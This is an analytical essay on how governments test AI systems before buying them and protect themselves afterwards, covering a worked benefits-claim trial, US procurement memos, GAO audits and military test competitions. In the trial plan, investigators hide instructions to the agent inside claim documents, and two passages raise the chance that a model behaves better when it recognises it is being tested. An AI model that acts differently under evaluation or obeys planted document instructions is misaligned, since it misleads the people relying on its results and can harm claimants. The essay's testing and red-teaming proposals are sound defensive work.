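| Agents with caseworkers | 900 other closed claims, plus 60 with wrong proposals | Errors and time after human checking |
| Opponents | 60 forged claims | Forgeries that the agent misses |
| Live claims | Four weeks of new claims, with the agent's proposals hidden from caseworkers | Disagreements with caseworkers |
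| Delivery and updates | 400 new claims each time | Changes from the tested version |

Two experienced caseworkers decide each closed claim again without seeing the original decision, and a third settles disagreements. The agency uses these new decisions as the answer key because some of its original ones were wrong. A serious error is a wrong decision on entitlement or a payment that is wrong by more than 5%.

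To pass, an agent must show with 95% confidence that it makes serious errors on fewer than 5% of ordinary claims. That allows at most 12 serious errors in the 400 random claims. An agent with a true error rate of 2% would pass about 94% of the time, but at 3% it would pass only a little over half the time. The 200 difficult claims are scored separately by type, so that good results on easy claims can't hide a failure with, say, self-employed people.

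Suppose Alder makes eight serious errors, Birch 11 and Cedar 19. The agency rejects Cedar because, although its observed error rate of 4.75% is below the 5% limit, the sample is too small to rule out a true rate above the limit. Alder and Birch have five errors in common, while Alder makes three others and Birch six. If the two agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about half the time by chance, so the agency keeps both.

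In the second stage, 30 caseworkers from ordinary offices get the training that all staff will receive. A random draw assigns 300 claims to Alder, 300 to Birch and 300 to caseworkers without AI. If times have a standard deviation of 15 minutes, the difference between two groups' average times has a margin of error of about 2.4 minutes. The agency has already decided that if the agents' error rates are too close to separate, it will choose the agent that saves more time, provided caseworkers make no more errors with it than without it.

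An agent that errs on 2% of claims would give caseworkers only about six mistakes to catch in 300 claims. The testers therefore add 60 claims with wrong proposals, taken where possible from the agents' own mistakes in the first stage. If caseworkers catch 36 of them, their catch rate is about 60%, give or take 12 points, so the agency should not count on human checking to remove most of the errors.

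In the third stage, fraud investigators alter payslips, invent tenants and hide instructions to the agent in document text. An agent that flags all 60 forgeries has shown that it would catch at least 95% of similar ones. The investigators then spend another week trying to fool the agents in any way they like, and the agency uses the results to fix weaknesses, not to rank the agents.

The leading agent then works on live claims for four weeks without affecting any decision. This makes it harder for the agent to recognise that it is being tested, although it might work this out when none of its requests for documents gets a reply. At delivery, the agency runs the tested and delivered versions side by side on new claims. The results on those claims also give a fairer forecast than the winner's first-stage score, which luck probably raised.

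If each decision takes half an hour, the first two stages need about 2,000 hours of caseworkers' time, slightly more than one person works in a year. That is a lot for a trial, but each percentage point on the rate of serious errors would affect 2,000 claims a year.

The plan leaves several risks untested. A fault that affects one claim in 2,000 would occur about 100 times a year but has only an 18% chance of appearing among the 400 random claims. Testing on closed claims doesn't measure how well the agent will handle next year's rules. Four weeks may miss the busiest season, and caseworkers who check proposals carefully during a trial may check them less carefully after six months. Fraudsters will learn which forgeries get through. The agency won't find out whether Cedar would have done better in use unless it pays to keep running Cedar on a sample of live claims after the award.

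## How governments now test AI before award and protect themselves afterwards

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for American federal agencies, has already instructed civilian agencies to do part of what the benefits agency does in that plan. The instructions are in memo M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025). The memo covers purchases that agencies put out to tender from the end of September 2025, and older contracts when agencies extend them. It exempts the intelligence agencies and national security systems, a category that includes weapons.

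### What the American rules require

Some of the memo's rules are much firmer than others.

| What agencies should get | Wording |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations in scenarios close to real use, during market research | "Should", where practicable |
| A test of proposed systems before the award | "Must", to the greatest extent practicable |
| A contractual right to monitor and evaluate the system regularly | "Must" |
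| Independent evaluations that use the agency's own data | "Must" |
| Data that the supplier can't see and that resemble real use | "Should" |
| Performance standards for new versions, or a return to the old version | "Encouraged" |
| Notice of new AI features | "Should consider" |

Under the memo, an agency that is short of time can skip the pre-award test by deciding that it isn't practicable. The memo also sets no minimum number of trials, so an hour spent using a supplier's chatbot could count as a test.

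The rule about hidden data is among the contract terms for monitoring, so an agency could choose a product using tasks that every supplier had seen and test it on hidden data only after the award. But the rule refers to "any independent evaluations", so a careful agency might apply it to the competition too. Suppliers may run the monitoring tests themselves if the agency watches closely and, where practicable, gets results detailed enough to verify. Ontario's test of AI scribes would not have met that standard, because suppliers ran the recordings unobserved.

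*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the Pentagon's newest guidance, a memo of October 20, 2026 that gives military buyers templates for enforcing President Trump's order that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral. The guidance also supports a later OMB memo, M-26-04. Buyers must get enough information from the contractor to judge whether a model complies. As Harper describes it, this is mainly a check of documents, much like Ontario's request that suppliers describe their safeguards against bias, so a model could pass without anyone measuring how well it does the buyer's work.

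### What agencies do in practice

Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examines 13 purchases by the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government. The auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed officials at those agencies and the Department of Commerce. They chose the 13 purchases for variety, so the sample doesn't indicate how common any problem is. The contracts date from September 2018 to February 2025, before M-25-22 was issued, so the report can't show the memo's effects. GAO's summary says the memo encourages testing before the award, although Vought wrote "must".

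Officials at all five agencies found it hard to decide how to test AI, before and after the award. Those at NIST said no well-defined universal test exists because AI services vary so much. All five agencies also had too little access to experts. At Veterans Affairs, the team buying a system to help assess benefit claims struggled to write good criteria for choosing a supplier. A team like that would benefit greatly from a plan like the one for Alder, Birch and Cedar, but would have trouble writing one.

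Some AI reaches agencies without a competition. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the supplier added a chatbot GSA had not asked for. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract for a tool that helps communities plan for disasters, because a new contract would have taken too long. FEMA then found that it could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award.

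GSA tests several models for reliability before it signs multi-year contracts for USAi, its chatbot platform for federal staff. It also tracks results over time, partly to see whether new versions justify their prices, which are often much higher.

None of the four agencies that made the 13 purchases systematically collected lessons from them. In January 2023, Veterans Affairs dropped SoKat, a program that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts, because it improved too little on existing tools to justify the extra cost. Officials did not document what they had learned, although the department has several other AI projects on suicide prevention. FEMA staff noticed that a program for assessing disaster damage from aerial images had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling. They also expected it to be less accurate in regions unlike those in its training images. They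 told the supplier but kept no record, and FEMA continued with that supplier for another 12 months.

### Why nobody can measure predictive validity

Measuring how well demonstrations predict performance in use requires comparable figures from before the award and after deployment, and an agency that doesn't record how a product performed won't have the later figures. Asking officials years later is a poor substitute, because people who know that a product failed may remember its demonstration as worse than it was.

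Even with good records, a few purchases would be too few to show how well demonstrations predict performance in deployment. Suppose all 13 purchases had comparable scores from demonstration and deployment, with a correlation of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.07 to 0.82, so demonstrations could be anything from useless to excellent predictors. With 100 purchases, the interval would narrow to 0.34 to 0.63. Few agencies buy 100 similar AI systems, so they would have to pool their records.

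GAO recommended that the four agencies collect lessons and submit them to a shared repository that GSA manages, and all four agreed. This should help buyers write better contracts. But GAO asked for lessons and best practices, such as contract clauses, and didn't specifically mention test scores. Under Vought's memo, only executive branch agencies can use the repository, so outside researchers could not analyse it.

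A useful record could fit on one page. It would give the version tested, the tasks and conditions, every bidder's score, and the winner's score on the same measure after six months of use.

### Competitions with orders to follow

Military buyers are shortening the time between demonstration and purchase. In September 2026, suppliers showed counter-drone products at Falcon Peak, a month-long exercise run by U.S. Northern Command. Joint Interagency Task Force 401 is an Army-led group that buys such products. Its director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said the task force would buy some of the equipment "because that was the contract we made with industry," and that he expected decisions in "days, not weeks" (Vincent, 2026, *How AI agents are informing JIATF-401’s procurement plans after Falcon Peak*).

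Falcon Peak had an advantage over many older competitions because it followed common standards for testing counter-drone products. The Pentagon published the standards earlier in 2026, and testers have measured the same things at every event since. The task force puts the results in a database that AI agents can search. Ross gave the example of asking for a radar that costs no more than $15,000 and detects small drones at one to four kilometres, and getting a ranked table of everything tested in the past ten years. Most of those ten years came before the common standards, so a ranking could mix results that aren't comparable. But if military units added measurements from the products they use, the database would hold both the test results and the field results needed to measure predictive validity.

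The promise to buy is a weakness because a buyer that has told suppliers to expect orders can't easily conclude that none of the products was good enough.

The task force's next competition, a shoot-off between high-energy lasers that destroy drones, should begin at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah by mid-December 2026. The Pentagon chose seven teams from 13 written proposals (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon IDs companies and systems that will participate in high-energy laser ‘shoot-off’*). It may have rejected the best laser at that stage, just as the Air Force might have rejected the YF-16 if it had judged the two fighters on paper.

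The lasers will fire at real drones in planned scenarios, above and below the horizon. This will be good evidence that a laser can track and destroy a drone, but poor evidence of how it will perform in fog or after six months of use by ordinary soldiers. The Pentagon still has to equip its ranges before it can safely test such lasers in realistic combat conditions, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). Yet Ross wants a successful performance to lead immediately to an order that lets suppliers start building production lines. The Army similarly committed to the Sergeant York gun before it knew how the gun would perform in an operational test.

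### A smaller office for operational tests

The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, now has fewer people to check what such competitions produce. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the number had recovered to 45 by January 2026.

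The office's oversight list shrank from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Officials had cancelled or merged some of the missing programmes, so the loss of oversight was smaller than the drop in numbers. The gap in oversight is larger for programmes on a fast-track route that skips many of the usual steps. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of about 110 such programmes, according to *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026).

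In its latest annual report, DOT&E judges the effectiveness, suitability and survivability of systems for which it had enough data. An effective system can carry out its missions, a suitable one is reliable and practical to operate, and a survivable one can withstand attack, including cyberattack.

| Verdict | Fiscal year 2025 | Previous nine years |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 4 of 11 (36%) | 53% |
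| Suitable | 3 of 13 (23%) | 48% |
| Survivable | 6 of 12 (50%) | 30% |

Of the seven systems that did not count as effective, the office judged four partly effective. The samples are too small to show that weapons are getting worse. If the true rate of effective systems were still 53%, chance alone would produce four or fewer effective systems out of 11 about one time in five. The fiscal year ended only four months after Hegseth's order, so these results are weak evidence about the effects of the cuts. In 10 of its 28 evaluations, the office lacked the data for a full assessment because the weapons were still in early tests or early use.

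The public can no longer find these reports easily. According to POGO, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website on July 30, 2026, although the files were still at their old addresses in mid-August. POGO argues that the removal broke the law. A defence official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but researchers need the reports to compare how a weapon performs in a competition with how it performs in later tests.

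### The case for speed and the case for testing

In a speech that Scanlon quotes, Hegseth argued for taking more risks when buying weapons so that troops face fewer when they fight. A base with an imperfect defence against drones may well be safer than one still waiting for a better one. The argument also applies to AI that improves quickly. Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that some contracts take two years to award, and that at this pace agencies are no longer buying innovation. After two years, a careful test of the original model would be of little use.

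Staff at the testing office, however, told GAO that the cuts made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. GAO identified this as a risk but did not name any weapon in which it had happened. With fewer people looking for shortfalls, the lack of known cases is only weak reassurance. Buying a weapon early reduces the danger to troops only if it works, and they may rely on it too much if nobody has found its faults.

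The two sides agree on some points. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* recommends that fast programmes start with mature technology or develop immature technology separately, and the Pentagon accepted the recommendation. The Army's practice of buying a few counter-drone systems and trying them before ordering in bulk might also suit both sides.

### Small first orders and second suppliers

Suppose an agency wants 1,000 licences for an AI system at $1,000 each, and thinks there is a 20% chance that the system will prove useless. If it commits to all 1,000, its expected loss is $200,000. Now suppose it first buys 50 licences at $1,500 each, and buys the other 950 at the normal price only if the system works. It pays $25,000 extra if the system works and loses $75,000 if it doesn't, so its expected loss falls to $35,000. The small order is worthwhile unless the delay costs the agency more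 than $165,000. Waiting might easily cost that much for a weapon in wartime, but probably not for an office chatbot.

When a government places a small order, the supplier takes on the risk of unsold products. The Pentagon's Maven programme, which uses AI to pick out possible targets in images, gave several companies relatively small contracts so that it could test their products before making larger commitments. GAO lists this among the programme's lessons but doesn't report how well the tests predicted later performance, so the benefit is uncertain.

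Suppliers may game this arrangement because the larger order depends on how the small one goes. A supplier may give the first 50 users its best engineers and fastest support, so the trial can become a longer demonstration. An agency can limit this by measuring results at ordinary offices and recording every visit and repair by the supplier's staff.

Keeping a second supplier protects the buyer if it chose the wrong one. It can also let the buyer check whether the competition ranked the two correctly. The benefits agency could give Alder 80% of its claims and Birch 20%, assigned at random so that neither gets easier claims. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 2% and 3%, the agency would have to check about 3,800 claims from each.

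The agency would pay for two sets of training and technical work, and Birch might neglect a product that earns it so little. The two companies might also accept their shares of the work and stop competing on price. The memo requires protections against dependence on one supplier, such as data the agency can move elsewhere, but it doesn't require a second supplier. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. It can still choose among them, but it won't learn which is best unless it gives them comparable work. The evidence that competition between prototypes lowers weapon costs is weak, because it depended on how researchers classified one satellite control system.

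### Trial operation and payment by results

An agency can run a new system alongside its existing staff while the staff keep making the decisions. The system's errors then do little harm, though the agency pays for the same work twice. Veterans Affairs retired SoKat before it entered production, so it avoided relying on a tool that added too little. GAO doesn't describe how the department compared SoKat with its existing tools, so the case supports running a trial but not any particular trial design.

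A supplier could have its own workers correct the output during the trial, as Nate's contractors allegedly filled in for its software. Staff can also spoil the comparison unintentionally if they see the AI's answer before deciding, because they may copy it and make high agreement look like high accuracy.

Payment by results makes the supplier bear some of the cost if its demonstration overstated what the product can do. Suppose a hospital pays $2 for each AI-written note, and the supplier refunds $10 for each bad note beyond five per hundred. A supplier that demonstrated 95 good notes per hundred but delivers 80 must refund $150 of the $200 it charged. A supplier that knows its demonstration was flattering will probably raise its price or not bid, so the refund clause can give the buyer evidence about the product before the award. The clause won't do this if the supplier is also mistaken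 about its product, for example because the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

Refunds also give the supplier a reason to lower the hospital's error count, whether or not the notes improve. If the hospital counts doctors' corrections, the supplier profits when doctors miss mistakes or struggle to find the correction button. The hospital can also get larger refunds by marking good notes as wrong. Having an independent reviewer check a random sample of notes would reduce both problems. The measure also has to match the job. The Sergeant York's warranty covered failures to meet specifications but not the gun's failure to protect troops from distant helicopters. Vought likewise tells agencies to consider carefully whether their measures match the outcomes they want.

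Most of the evidence for such clauses comes from contracts that lacked them. Maven's early contracts had no clear requirements, and officials could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries they needed. Officials are now adding measures of model performance before awarding follow-on contracts. GSA chose to pay for USAi by use, which protects it from buying unneeded licences, but a supplier paid this way can earn as much from a wrong answer as from a right one.

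### Updates and the right to leave

Retesting after updates guards against a decline in performance after the award, but the buyer should compare each new version with the one that won the contract as well as with the previous one. If a test can reliably detect only falls of five points or more, five updates that each lower a system's score by two points could take it from 95 to 85 without any comparison of consecutive versions revealing the decline. A supplier might also describe a large change as routine maintenance, so the contract should require a retest after any change to the model or its instructions.

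If a new version fails, the memo encourages agencies to make the supplier restore the old one. Keeping an old version running can be expensive, so the buyer should agree in advance how long the supplier must keep it available.

The right to end a contract limits how long a buyer has to pay for a disappointing product. Suppliers can weaken this protection by charging little at first and raising the price once the agency's data and routines depend on the product. Proposals for AI targeting software in the Army's new XM-30 combat vehicle included licence fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year in total. The Army rejected them, which would have been much harder once it had built its vehicles around the software.

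An agency can also stop using a system more easily if it owns what the system has produced. FEMA could not share the results of its damage-assessment program with state and federal partners because it had not obtained the necessary data rights when it awarded the contract. The memo now tells agencies to settle data rights in the contract and, where practicable, to decide in advance what would make them stop using a system.

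By February 2026, agencies had retired three of the 13 AI systems that GAO examined: SoKat and FEMA's damage-assessment program and planning tool. GAO gives a reason only for SoKat, so these cases don't show whether exit clauses made it easier to stop using the systems. Even with a good exit clause, an agency will find it hard to stop using a system if it has let go of the people who used to do the work.
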